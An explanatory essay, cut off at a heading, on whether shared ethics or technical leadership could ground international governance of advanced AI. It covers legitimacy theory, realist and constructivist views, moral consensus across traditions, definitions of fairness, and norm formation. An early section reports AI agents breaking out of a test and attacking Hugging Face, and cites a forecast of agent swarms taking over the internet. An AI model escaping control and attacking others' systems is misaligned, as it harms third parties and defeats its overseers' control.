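# Shared Ethics or Technical Leadership as the Basis for Governing Advanced AI

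## What it means to ground the governance of AI

The governance of advanced AI consists of the laws, standards, institutions and agreements people use to try to steer the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors, up to systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Part of this is ordinary domestic law. The international part is harder because no legislature can write laws for all states, no police force can compel them all, and governments, companies and religious bodies disagree about what international rules for AI could be based on instead.

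The disagreement came into the open over a few days in September 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, asked AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. His competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon backed him, with Musk writing "Dario is right", according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*. President Donald Trump disagreed, telling reporters on 13 September that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’* also reports him saying that some guardrails were possible. Commentators in China's state-backed press dismissed the executives' plan as a "Cold War playbook" for preserving American hegemony,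 as in Global Times' *Targeting China’s AI*. Washington and Beijing nevertheless agreed at the end of the month to open official talks by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

### Justification, content and compliance

Asking what grounds a rule means asking at least three things: what justifies it, where its content comes from, and what makes people comply with it. For example, children's safety justifies a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour outside a school. It doesn't determine the exact number, since 28 or 32 would protect them about as well. The number comes from what engineers know about stopping distances and what the town council was willing to vote for. Many drivers slow down because there is a speed camera, including some who don't care about children's safety. Drivers who care a great deal about it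 may still speed when they are late for work.

The same separation applies to AI. If every government sincerely agreed that AI must not endanger humanity, that agreement would justify a rule. But it would not settle how many weeks of testing a new model needs, and it would do little to reassure a government that suspected its rival of cheating. Conversely, two rivals might both obey a ban on some kind of AI-run cyberattack out of fear alone, even if each thought the other's morals abominable.

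The justification for a rule can also become part of why people keep it, a link that theories of legitimacy help explain. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate when the people under it believe it has the right to rule. In the normative sense, it is legitimate when it has that right, whatever they believe. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, Weber thought the belief mattered because faith in a social order makes people's conduct steadier than self-interest or habit does. Immanuel Kant saw an influence in the other direction, from legal order to people's motives. A coercive legal order relieves people of the worry that others will free-ride on their restraint, and after living under it for a while they may come to value the duty for its own sake.

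Philosophers who use "legitimate" normatively disagree about what makes an authority legitimate. Thomas Hobbes held that an effective sovereign was legitimate as long as he protected the citizens, whether they had chosen him or he had taken power by threat. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher of the late twentieth century, set a stricter test, under which an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A country with the most advanced AI might pass Raz's test in a narrow field, for example if its evaluators were the best at identifying dangerous models. It is hard to see how that expertise would entitle it to decide who may buy chips or how the world should share the profits.

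David Beetham's test of legitimacy falls between asking whether people believe power is legitimate and asking whether it is morally right. He considers a power relationship legitimate if one can justify it in terms of the beliefs of the people in it. This matters a good deal between states, because a defence of American leadership that starts from liberal democracy may satisfy Americans but persuade no one in Beijing.

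Legitimation, by contrast, is the activity of using words and procedures to make a position of power appear rightful. Both rightful authorities and usurpers do it. So evidence that a moral argument helps the person making it is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

### Why AI might need rules between states

The usual case for governing AI internationally, rather than leaving each country to regulate its own developers, begins with harms that cross borders. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents (programs that pursue a task through many steps without supervision) broke out of an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Amodei says the damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at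 a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The timing is one executive's forecast and deserves caution. Such an attack could cross borders whenever it happened, because computers in every country share the same network, and a licence from one government does not protect computers in other countries.

The Hugging Face attack is an example of loss of control, in which a system pursues ends that its developers did not set and may not be able to stop. Misuse is a different danger, in which the system helps a user who wants to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Two Chinese agencies, the Standardization Administration and the Cyberspace Administration, share Americans' worry about control. They have said that AI needs monitoring because it may go beyond human control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

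Rules that bind only one country can put it at a military disadvantage. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) sets out Amodei's argument that if American companies slowed down by more than their present lead, Chinese projects could overtake them. A government that fears this has a reason to want rules that also bind its rivals, but if it thinks such rules are unattainable, it has an equally good reason to want no rules at all.

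The small number of frontier developers also makes an agreement easier to imagine. According to a White House report that Kumari cites via *Fortune*, the United States has 74 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, and *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) puts Chinese laboratories only months behind American ones. An agreement between two governments could therefore cover most of the frontier, and would be far easier to reach than one among two hundred. But it would leave everyone else living under rules they had no part in writing. It would also be hard to extend beyond the frontier, where developers are more numerous. Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run, made up 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face in 2025, and no treaty can recall a model once thousands of people have copies.

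Not everyone accepts that there is a problem to solve. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Jensen Huang, who heads the chip designer Nvidia, considers the risks overblown and that Trump has called the alarm a hoax. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, told companies that if their models frightened them, they could slow down without anyone's permission. If these men are right, there is little safety case for international rules, though the military case remains. Some American legislators think the executives' proposals are far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to outlaw any AI too powerful for humans to control. Casar and Amodei would justify their rules in much the same way, but they disagree about what the rules should be.

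### How theorists explain rules without a world government

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of a government above states, not chaos. Stefano Guzzini, a political scientist, points out that realists and their idealist opponents both started from the assumption of anarchy. The two schools disagree about how much follows from it.

Realists think that states, with nobody to protect them, must look after their own survival, so they put power and security first and watch what their rivals gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* traces this outlook to Thucydides, the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of the growing power of Athens. A realist would expect governments to treat AI as a source of power, to distrust any limit that might keep them behind a rival, and to abandon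 an agreement once it stopped serving their interests.

Realists need not think morality irrelevant, though some do, and others hold that states use moral language only to excuse what they were going to do anyway. The classical realists of the mid-twentieth century, such as Hans Morgenthau and Reinhold Niebuhr, accepted moral judgement in foreign affairs but objected to moralism, meaning moral talk that ignores political facts. They saw an ethical value in prudence, the careful weighing of consequences. The Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, describes their position as one in which political reality is the ground of morality and no excuse for discarding it. Thucydides' history also offers doubtful support for the cynical view. In it, Athenian envoys tell the people of the small island of Melos to leave justice out of the discussion and surrender.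 Athens destroys Melos, but then overreaches in Sicily and loses the war.

Liberal institutionalists accept that states are self-interested and live under anarchy, but still expect lasting cooperation. Robert Keohane gave the view its best-known statement in the 1980s. Institutions make bargaining easier and provide information about who is keeping their promises. States also deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats now will be worse off in later dealings. For AI, this suggests starting with routine measures such as shared testing methods, incident reports and regular meetings, and expecting agreements to grow where these work.

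Constructivists doubt that interests are fixed. They argue that what a state wants depends partly on how it sees itself and its rivals, and on norms, the shared standards of proper conduct for a given kind of actor. Alexander Wendt wrote in 1992 that "anarchy is what states make of it." On this view, the American and Chinese governments are in a race partly because both describe AI as a race. Governments could also come to follow a norm, such as one requiring a human to make every decision to launch a nuclear weapon, without calculating whether it serves their interests.

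Cosmopolitans hold that individual people, wherever they live, are what ultimately matters morally, and that states matter because of what they do for people. On this view, rules for AI must be justifiable to a farmer in Malawi as much as to a voter in Ohio. Cosmopolitans mainly argue about how rules can be justified and make few predictions about what governments will do, while realists and institutionalists mainly argue about compliance. A person can therefore agree with cosmopolitans about why AI needs rules and with realists about who will follow them.

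### Four answers

Politicians and writers on AI rarely use these academic labels. Most of their proposals fit one of four answers or combine several.

**Common principles.** On this view, people of every culture share enough morality to justify rules for AI and decide what they should be, and governments will follow the rules because they believe in them or would be ashamed to be seen breaking them. The idea is ancient. Cicero believed in a natural moral law that applied between states as well as within them. *China Daily*, the Chinese state's English-language newspaper, gave a present-day version when it replied to Amodei that the promise of AI lies in "serving humanity's common good", according to Tom's Hardware. The same piece also appealed to the two countries' interests, recommending that China and the United States cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone.

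**The leader's power.** In this view, whoever is ahead sets the terms, and others comply because they depend on the leader's technology or are too weak to resist. Trump is the obvious proponent. He does not rule out guardrails, but he wants the lead secured first, and he has said that the only safeguard the nation needs is a strong and smart president. Drexel, who rejects this view, says Americans who hold it usually expect that once the United States has a decisive advantage, its values will spread without further effort, much as British law and language spread in the age of steam.

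**A coalition that shares values and holds the lead.** In this approach, it matters who leads. Democratic states would pool their technical advantage, base the rules on their common values, and use the advantage to bring others in on conditions. Amodei is the clearest advocate. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* summarizes his January 2026 essay as arguing that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. The coalition would also bind its own companies, which distinguishes the proposal from simply claiming the benefits of winning.

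**Mutual interest with verification.** Rivals who fear the same disasters will each hold back as long as they can check that the other is doing so, even without common values or a common leader. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, came close to this view on 10 November 2026, when he said that the US and China should have no illusions about their differences but should still guard against shared risks. The plans in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) include exchanging methods for testing models and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, though neither amounts to inspection. Amodei is stricter about verification. Kumari reports his view that a deal with authoritarian governments would need either strong verification or a scope so narrow that cheating could not bring an existential military advantage.

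Amodei thus relies on the coalition for the near future and on mutual interest for any settlement with China, and the two are compatible. A government could also justify its rules by common principles, take their content from the standards of a few leading countries, and count on fear of a shared disaster to make its rivals follow them.

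## How far moral agreement about AI reaches

Anyone who wants to base rules for AI on shared principles has to show that people do share some. This is easier than it sounds, because people can agree on a rule without sharing a religion or a philosophy. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who joined the debates around the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the late 1940s, told of a meeting where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

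### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls developed the best-known theory of this kind of agreement in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He asked how a democracy could stay just and stable when its citizens would never agree about God or the good life. He proposed an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same political principles for different moral or religious reasons. A Catholic might support freedom of worship because forced faith is worthless, a follower of Kant because it respects autonomy, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. Rawls also required each of them to hold the principle as a moral commitment, so that they would keep to it even if their group became strong enough to abandon it.

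Rawls had in mind the citizens of one democracy, who share courts, elections and a constitutional tradition. American and Chinese officials share none of these. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), his book on relations between peoples, he expected decent non-liberal societies to accept only a short list of urgent rights, such as freedom from slavery and security against mass murder, and not to give every religion equal liberty. His work therefore suggests that an international consensus would cover much less than a domestic one.

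In *Thick and Thin* (1994), the political theorist Michael Walzer distinguished the "thin" morality that crosses borders from the detailed, local "thick" kind. The book opens with television pictures of marchers in Prague in 1989, carrying signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Walzer knew at once that they wanted an end to official lies and arbitrary arrests, and he could have marched with them. But he expected that when the same people came to design a health service, they would argue from their own history, and an American would have little to add. In his view, people start with thick moralities and discover the overlap in moments of crisis. The overlap consists mostly of prohibitions, such as rules against murder, torture and tyranny. If he is right, governments should find it easier to agree on what no AI system may do than on who should receive the profits from AI.

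The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that judges with incompatible theories of law often agree on the case in front of them. Similarly, people may agree to protect an endangered species because they believe in duties to animals, because they think God made it, or because it might yield a medicine. Sunstein contrasted this with people endorsing an abstraction such as equality and then arguing about what it requires. Agreement on abstractions is common in constitutions, where it postpones the argument, and most published principles for AI are also abstractions.

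In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied Rawls's idea to the question of what values developers should build into AI systems. Much of his reasoning also applies to the separate question of what treaties should contain. He argues that even if philosophers discovered the true moral theory, they could not prove it to everyone, so designing a powerful technology around it would impose it on people who reject it. Leaving the choice to each country would not solve the problem, because some governments are oppressive and a global technology carries its design from one country to another, as the internet did.

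Gabriel suggests looking for principles that people with different beliefs already support, or that they would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they don't know their own place in the world. He thinks people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe, would rule out actions that benefit nobody, and might insist on human control and limits to inequality. He also says an actual consensus would have to include many cultures, give concrete guidance, and keep people's support once they have lived under it. In 2020 he thought talk of such a consensus might be premature.

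In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) were more hopeful. They argue that people often underestimate how much mistrust between East Asia and the West comes from misunderstanding rather than real disagreement. The idea of a clash between "Eastern" and "Western" ethics also ignores the many traditions each label covers. Gabbott, in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, considers the paper remarkable because commentators usually focus on the tensions.

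Their evidence came partly from a July 2019 workshop with scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions. Several participants knew of meetings on Chinese AI whose organisers had excluded Chinese participants. Such exclusions show mistrust and cause further misunderstanding, but they can't show that misunderstanding matters more than disagreement. Scholars who attend a workshop on cross-cultural trust are also likely to be optimists. Better understanding might reveal that two governments disagree more than they thought.

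The paper is more useful where it separates subjects that need international agreement from those that don't. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues see no need for cultures to weigh the trade-offs of AI in healthcare the same way, but they do want agreement on automated targeting, on military systems that act too fast for human judgement, and on systems built in one region and used in another. This leaves much less to agree on, although governments are least willing to bind themselves on military uses.

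### What people and institutions say they value

Researchers have tried to measure moral agreement by counting the principles that organisations publish. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena recorded which principles appeared in 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Dignity and solidarity, which are both central ideas in Catholic social teaching, appeared in only 13 and six respectively.

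In 2020, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 prominent documents and found eight recurring themes. Every document included fairness and non-discrimination, while 69 per cent included human control of technology. In 2023, Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 guidelines and sorted their contents into 17 principles. Transparency was again the most common, appearing in about 82 per cent of the documents. Safety and reliability came second and fairness third, each in more than three quarters. The percentages from the three studies cannot be read as a trend, because each team chose its documents and defined its categories differently.

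A more serious weakness of the counts is who wrote the documents. Gabriel points out that companies produced the largest share of the guidelines in the 2019 survey, and that very few came from Africa, Central Asia or South and Central America. About two thirds of the 200 documents in the 2023 review came from Western Europe and North America. A company that copies a well-regarded list adds one to the count without adding any independent moral judgement. Jobin and her co-authors themselves found that the documents diverged over what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. Rawls's account allows people to support the same principles for different reasons, but they must mean the same thing by them.

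The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018, asked visitors to a website to choose which of two groups a driverless car with failed brakes would kill. The researchers varied nine features, including the number of people and their age, sex and fitness, and collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People nearly everywhere preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied. People in a cluster of mostly Asian countries cared less about sparing the young, and those in a cluster of mostly Latin American countries had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

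These results would be a poor basis for rules. The visitors chose to take part, and the game forced them to pick a victim. In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating the lives equally, and most people chose it for features such as age and sex. Part of the apparent agreement on sparing the young may therefore have come from the experiment's design. A German government commission had already said in 2017 that driverless cars must not choose victims by personal characteristics.

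Opinion surveys cover governance more directly. In late 2024 and early 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China. About 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation, and roughly three quarters wanted international law to play a part. People disagree more about whom to trust with regulating it. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, not including China, whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI well. The median share who did was 53 per cent for the European Union, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Many people can therefore want international rules while deeply distrusting the governments most able to make them. Neither survey shows what people want the rules to contain.

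Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, studied the morals that newspapers draw. They gathered 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and 4,000 articles on other subjects for comparison. They used two language models to summarise the moral of each article in a sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. North American stories used words such as risk, greed, exploitation and bias more often, and progress, cooperation and community less often.

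North American stories about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than stories from other regions to carry a cautionary moral. That gap alone doesn't show that North Americans have a different moral view of AI, because their newspapers were gloomier about everything. The models rated 33 per cent of North American AI stories negative, against 13 to 15 per cent elsewhere, and 41 per cent of North American stories on other subjects. After Piper and Pearman adjusted for the articles' general tone, the gap in cautionary morals fell to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn.

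The adjustment may remove too much, since a story that warns about AI is negative partly because of the warning. The two models' keyword rankings were also only weakly to moderately similar. English-language papers in China or the Middle East largely serve foreigners and an educated minority, so they are a doubtful guide to what most people there think. Still, the study is a good reason not to infer a clash of values from the tone of each country's press.

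### Dignity, relationships and rights

Religious and philosophical traditions offer reasons for moral agreement, which surveys only measure. The most prominent recent attempt to offer such reasons came from the Catholic Church. Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal letter of papal teaching, is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. Its reference to the "res novae", or new things, of the present recalls *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 letter in which Leo XIII responded to industrial labour. Leo XIV presents the Church's social doctrine as developing through discernment and dialogue with the human sciences, so he is applying an old teaching to AI rather than inventing a new ethics for it.

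Catholic social teaching starts from two premises. The first is that every person has dignity because they are made in the image of God, however intelligent or useful they are. The second is that societies exist for the common good, which the Second Vatican Council described in the 1960s as the conditions that let groups and individuals reach their fulfilment. The common good differs from total welfare. If an AI system made a country richer by making a tenth of its people superfluous, a utilitarian might weigh the gain against the loss. A Catholic would object that the gain does not serve the common good if it excludes a tenth of the people.

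The Council also said that as nations come to depend on each other, the common good extends to all humanity, so its teaching about persons leads to demands on states. John XXIII had argued in 1963 that this universal common good required a public authority with worldwide reach. He said nations had to establish it by consent, because an authority imposed by powerful countries would serve the few. His argument contradicts the view that whoever leads in AI should set the terms. Leo's predecessor, Francis, applied the tradition to AI when he asked governments for a binding treaty and told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

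David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, thinks the new encyclical strengthens international norms on social justice and the laws of war, as well as the case for multilateral institutions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, he says the encyclical closely echoes established principles of international law. This looks like an overlapping consensus, in which believers and secular lawyers reach similar rules from different starting points. But those starting points are not wholly independent, since Christian thinkers helped to shape international law. A stronger test is whether a tradition that developed outside Christianity reaches similar rules.

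Confucianism is a fair choice, given China's importance to AI. Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BC, argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, without thinking of reward or reputation. He took this as evidence that all people have the beginnings of goodness. What people become depends on cultivation through relationships, such as those between parent and child, ruler and subject, or friends. A Confucian would therefore ask how an AI tutor or companion affects its users and their relationships with others, even if it violates nobody's rights. Unlike Catholic dignity, which is equal in everyone, Confucian concern is also stronger for people who are closer.

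In the *Analects*, his collected sayings, Confucius also says that people ruled by punishments will look for ways around them and feel no shame, while people led by virtue and ritual will feel shame and correct themselves. Applied to states, this would favour habits of consultation and good example over inspection. The idea is attractive if rulers are virtuous, but it offers little protection when one of them is not.

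The human-rights account is less ambitious about what makes a good life but more definite about what people are entitled to. Its supporters regard it as the best existing overlapping consensus. They can point to the drafting of the Universal Declaration. The Chinese diplomat P. C. Chang opposed basing rights on God or nature, and the Confucian idea of humaneness that he introduced became the word "conscience" in the first article. Gabriel notes that writers have since found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

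*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) argues that AI systems should respect human rights and that people should deploy them in ways that strengthen human-rights practice. It responds to the objection that rights are a Western idea and not universal by asking in what ways they are universal and in what ways they are relative, and by treating them as a baseline on which communities can build. This answers the concern that rights leave no room for local values, but it does less to answer a government that accepts the baseline and denies that its conduct falls below it.

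Even supporters disagree about which rights to include. According to Gabriel, negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, have wide support but leave most choices about AI open. Positive rights, such as the right to healthcare, would give developers much more guidance but have far less support. Human rights also mainly concern what states owe individuals, so they need some adapting before they can guide companies or AI systems.

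### What "fairness" requires in three places

Fairness is the obvious principle for testing how deep the agreement goes, because it appeared in every document that Fjeld and colleagues compared. An AI system that ranks job applicants might not use their sex as an input, but still recommend fewer women because it favours people with unbroken careers.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats hiring systems as high-risk, so developers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and must take steps to prevent them. EU law prohibits indirect as well as direct discrimination, so a neutral rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can show that it serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. The employer in this example would have to justify its preference for unbroken careers.

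The United States has no comparable general law on AI. Its civil rights law has long allowed workers to challenge hiring practices that have an unjustified "disparate impact" on one group, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality", and named diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to those standards. For the federal government, fairness now mainly means that a system treats individuals alike, and it may regard an adjustment in favour of women as unfair. But workers can still sue over disparate impact, and Illinois forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, so fairness has no single meaning within the United States either.

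Chinese rules also use fairness for other purposes. Regulations on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, forbid companies from charging customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits, and require delivery platforms to protect workers' interests when software assigns orders, pay and hours. The 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation and several other characteristics, and the same article requires them to uphold "core socialist values".

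All three governments would condemn an employer who told the system to reject women, but they disagree about whether unequal results are unfair in themselves. They also disagree about how to rank fairness against other goals, because even people who object to unequal results have to decide how much accuracy, money or commercial freedom to give up to reduce them. Chinese regulators also weigh political conformity, which European legislators would not accept as a reason to limit fairness.

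Governments differ most in how they apply moral principles to AI. In *AI's Great Power Paradox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, technology ethics researcher Emmie Hine compares the American and Chinese AI plans of July 2025. She finds that both governments want AI to benefit "the people" but disagree about who the people are. The Trump administration seems to mean Americans and perhaps their allies. China claims to mean the whole world, yet it subjects Uighurs in Xinjiang to AI-enabled surveillance and detention. Uighurs have no realistic way to invoke fairness against the police, although a Chinese shopper can invoke it against an online store. The EU's AI Act also has a gap, since it excludes systems used solely for military or national security purposes.

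Some of the disagreement would remain even among people with the same politics, for mathematical reasons. Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. Of 100 defendants in group A, 50 will reoffend, and of 100 in group B, 20 will. In both groups, the software flags 80 per cent of those who will reoffend, and 80 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in group A, 10 of whom will not reoffend, and 20 people in group B, four of whom will not. This means it wrongly flags 20 per cent of the 50 people in group A who will not reoffend, and 5 per cent of the 80 such people in group B.

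Flags are equally accurate for both groups, which satisfies one reasonable definition of fairness, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged, which violates another. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that when the groups' rates of reoffending differ, no imperfect tool can make its flags equally accurate for both groups and also make both kinds of error equally often in each. Somebody therefore has to choose between these definitions, and agreeing that the tool should be fair doesn't settle which one to use.

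### Do shared principles hide disagreement?

In 2019 Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher of technology, argued that terms used in AI ethics, such as fairness and human dignity, are too vague to guide action, and that people should hesitate to celebrate a consensus on principles that hide "deep political and normative disagreement". He also argued that a few broad principles work reasonably well in medicine because doctors have what AI developers largely lacked: a shared aim in helping the patient, a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and bodies that can strike them off.

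The example of fairness supports Mittelstadt, and so does a more specifically worded text. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, including China, adopted an ethics recommendation that opposes using AI for mass surveillance. If Hine is right about Xinjiang, China either approved this wording without accepting the rule or does not count what it does there as mass surveillance. In either case, countries' adopting a text without opposition is weak evidence that they agree on how to act.

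One reply is that a vague shared word is useful at first, because critics can hold a government to it and later negotiators can make it more precise. Constitutions have worked this way, but they had courts to decide what the words meant. No court has that authority over the United States and China, so each government can keep interpreting the word for itself.

Walzer's thin morality suggests a better reply, which is to seek agreement on a few prohibitions instead of on values in general. "Do not let an AI system launch a nuclear weapon" leaves far less to interpretation than "respect human dignity". A Catholic, a Confucian, a human-rights lawyer and an official who cares only about his own country's survival can all accept it without ranking fairness against growth or deciding who counts as the people. Sunstein found this kind of agreement among judges, who settle a particular case without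 trying to agree on the theory behind it.

Mittelstadt's objection also applies to prohibitions, though less strongly, because prohibitions need definitions. At a UN meeting in 2018, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in effect, and able to learn beyond what people expected. Hardly any weapon that an army would want has all five features. The United States requires its weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that permits some weapons to choose their own targets. Each government can therefore say it favours human control without giving up much. A prohibition avoids the objection only if outsiders can tell whether someone has broken it.

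Thin agreement on a short list of prohibitions would also leave open how fast companies may develop more capable models, who may buy advanced chips, and how countries should share the benefits. Someone who thinks the main danger of AI is catastrophe can accept those omissions more easily than someone who thinks it is injustice.

### The prohibitions with the widest support

The strongest candidates for moral agreement about AI are rules that extend older bans on acts people condemned long before AI made them easier. Nearly every state belongs to the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, so governments would have to accept very little that is new in a rule against using AI to help make such weapons. Most countries also criminalise sexual images of children, and many would apply the same judgement to AI-generated images, although some laws cover only pictures of real children.

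Fewer governments have formally endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, but they are the ones that matter most. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use these weapons. Moral horror and self-interest both support this position, since no leader wants a machine to start a war they did not choose.

Many governments support a ban on autonomous weapons that kill without human control, but support is weaker among those that could build them. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks on such weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. When a General Assembly committee returned to the subject in November 2025, the United States joined the opponents. Even more states have endorsed bans on social scoring and mass surveillance, through the UNESCO text, but these bans are the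 least secure of all for the reasons already given.

Support for a ban on building AI that humans could not control is the hardest to judge. Chinese agencies and American executives have described the danger in similar terms, and most of the guidelines that researchers have surveyed include human control. But no treaty bans building such AI, and the governments and companies that fear it disagree about whether they are close to building it.

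## How agreed principles become commitments that states keep

Governments can sincerely condemn an act and still commit it when they see an advantage. Anyone who hopes to govern AI by common principles therefore has to explain how shared moral judgements change what states do. The best-known explanation is the norm life cycle, which the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998).

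### The life cycle of a norm

A norm begins with advocates who persuade people to see something familiar as wrong, often by describing it in a new way. Finnemore and Sikkink call these advocates norm entrepreneurs. After the Battle of Solferino in 1859, the Swiss businessman Henry Dunant saw thousands of wounded soldiers lying untended. Most people thought of this as one of the miseries of war, but Dunant described it as a failure of duty. He campaigned for medical staff to have neutral status, which governments granted in the first Geneva Convention in 1864.

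Enough states then have to adopt the norm. The early ones usually need persuading, often by their own citizens. Finnemore and Sikkink found that after roughly a third of states had adopted a norm, many others tended to follow quickly, which they call a cascade. The latecomers join partly because their leaders want other governments' respect and don't want to be among the last holdouts. Which states join also matters, because a norm may be unable to achieve its purpose without certain states, which Finnemore and Sikkink call critical.

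Officials also write the norm into law and procedure, either before or after the cascade. Treaties and statutes define what counts as a breach and who responds to it, while army manuals and training courses make the rule part of somebody's job. Breaking the norm can then lead to sanctions, a trial or the loss of other governments' trust. If the process is completed, officials follow the norm without weighing these consequences, because breaking it no longer occurs to them.

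The campaign against anti-personnel landmines went through these steps unusually fast. Six charities and campaign groups launched it in 1992, drawing attention to farmers and children who lost limbs to mines years after a war had ended. By May 1997 about 60 governments supported a ban, and in December more than 120 signed a treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty still did much good because many other armies had used mines. However, a government that feels threatened enough may give up a norm it has already put into law. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

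Unlike the landmine treaty, a ban on dangerous kinds of AI could not succeed without the largest powers. Nearly all the companies that build the most capable systems are American or Chinese, so any rule about building them would need the support of both countries.

### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that this is partly because leaders came to regard using one as abhorrent. Fear of retaliation explains why the United States and the Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons on each other, but it explains less well why the United States did not use them in Korea, in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, when its opponents on the battlefield had none.

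Tannenwald's best evidence comes from what officials said in private. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" surrounding atomic weapons. They wanted to be free to use these weapons, so they had no reason to exaggerate the taboo's strength. Tannenwald argues that leaders at first feared the political cost of breaking the taboo, and that many later came to share the moral conviction behind it.

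Realists can explain the same restraint by self-interest. In Korea and Vietnam, the Soviet Union might have retaliated on behalf of its allies. Nuclear weapons also seemed to offer little military gain. Scientists advising the Pentagon reported in 1967 that nuclear weapons would do little good against enemy forces in Vietnam, and that the United States would suffer badly if its enemies used them on American bases. Colin Powell, the most senior American officer during the Gulf War, recalled a study that found it would take many nuclear weapons to seriously damage a single Iraqi division. The country with the strongest conventional forces also has selfish reasons to want nobody to use nuclear weapons.

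Public revulsion may be weaker than Tannenwald's account suggests. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, nearly 60 per cent of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers from dying in a ground war.

The private records are strong evidence that the taboo had some effect. But they can't show how large it was, because the United States gave up little by holding back in each of these wars. A rule that stopped companies from building something profitable, or armies from using something effective, would be a harder test of moral restraint.

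### A moral ban without inspectors

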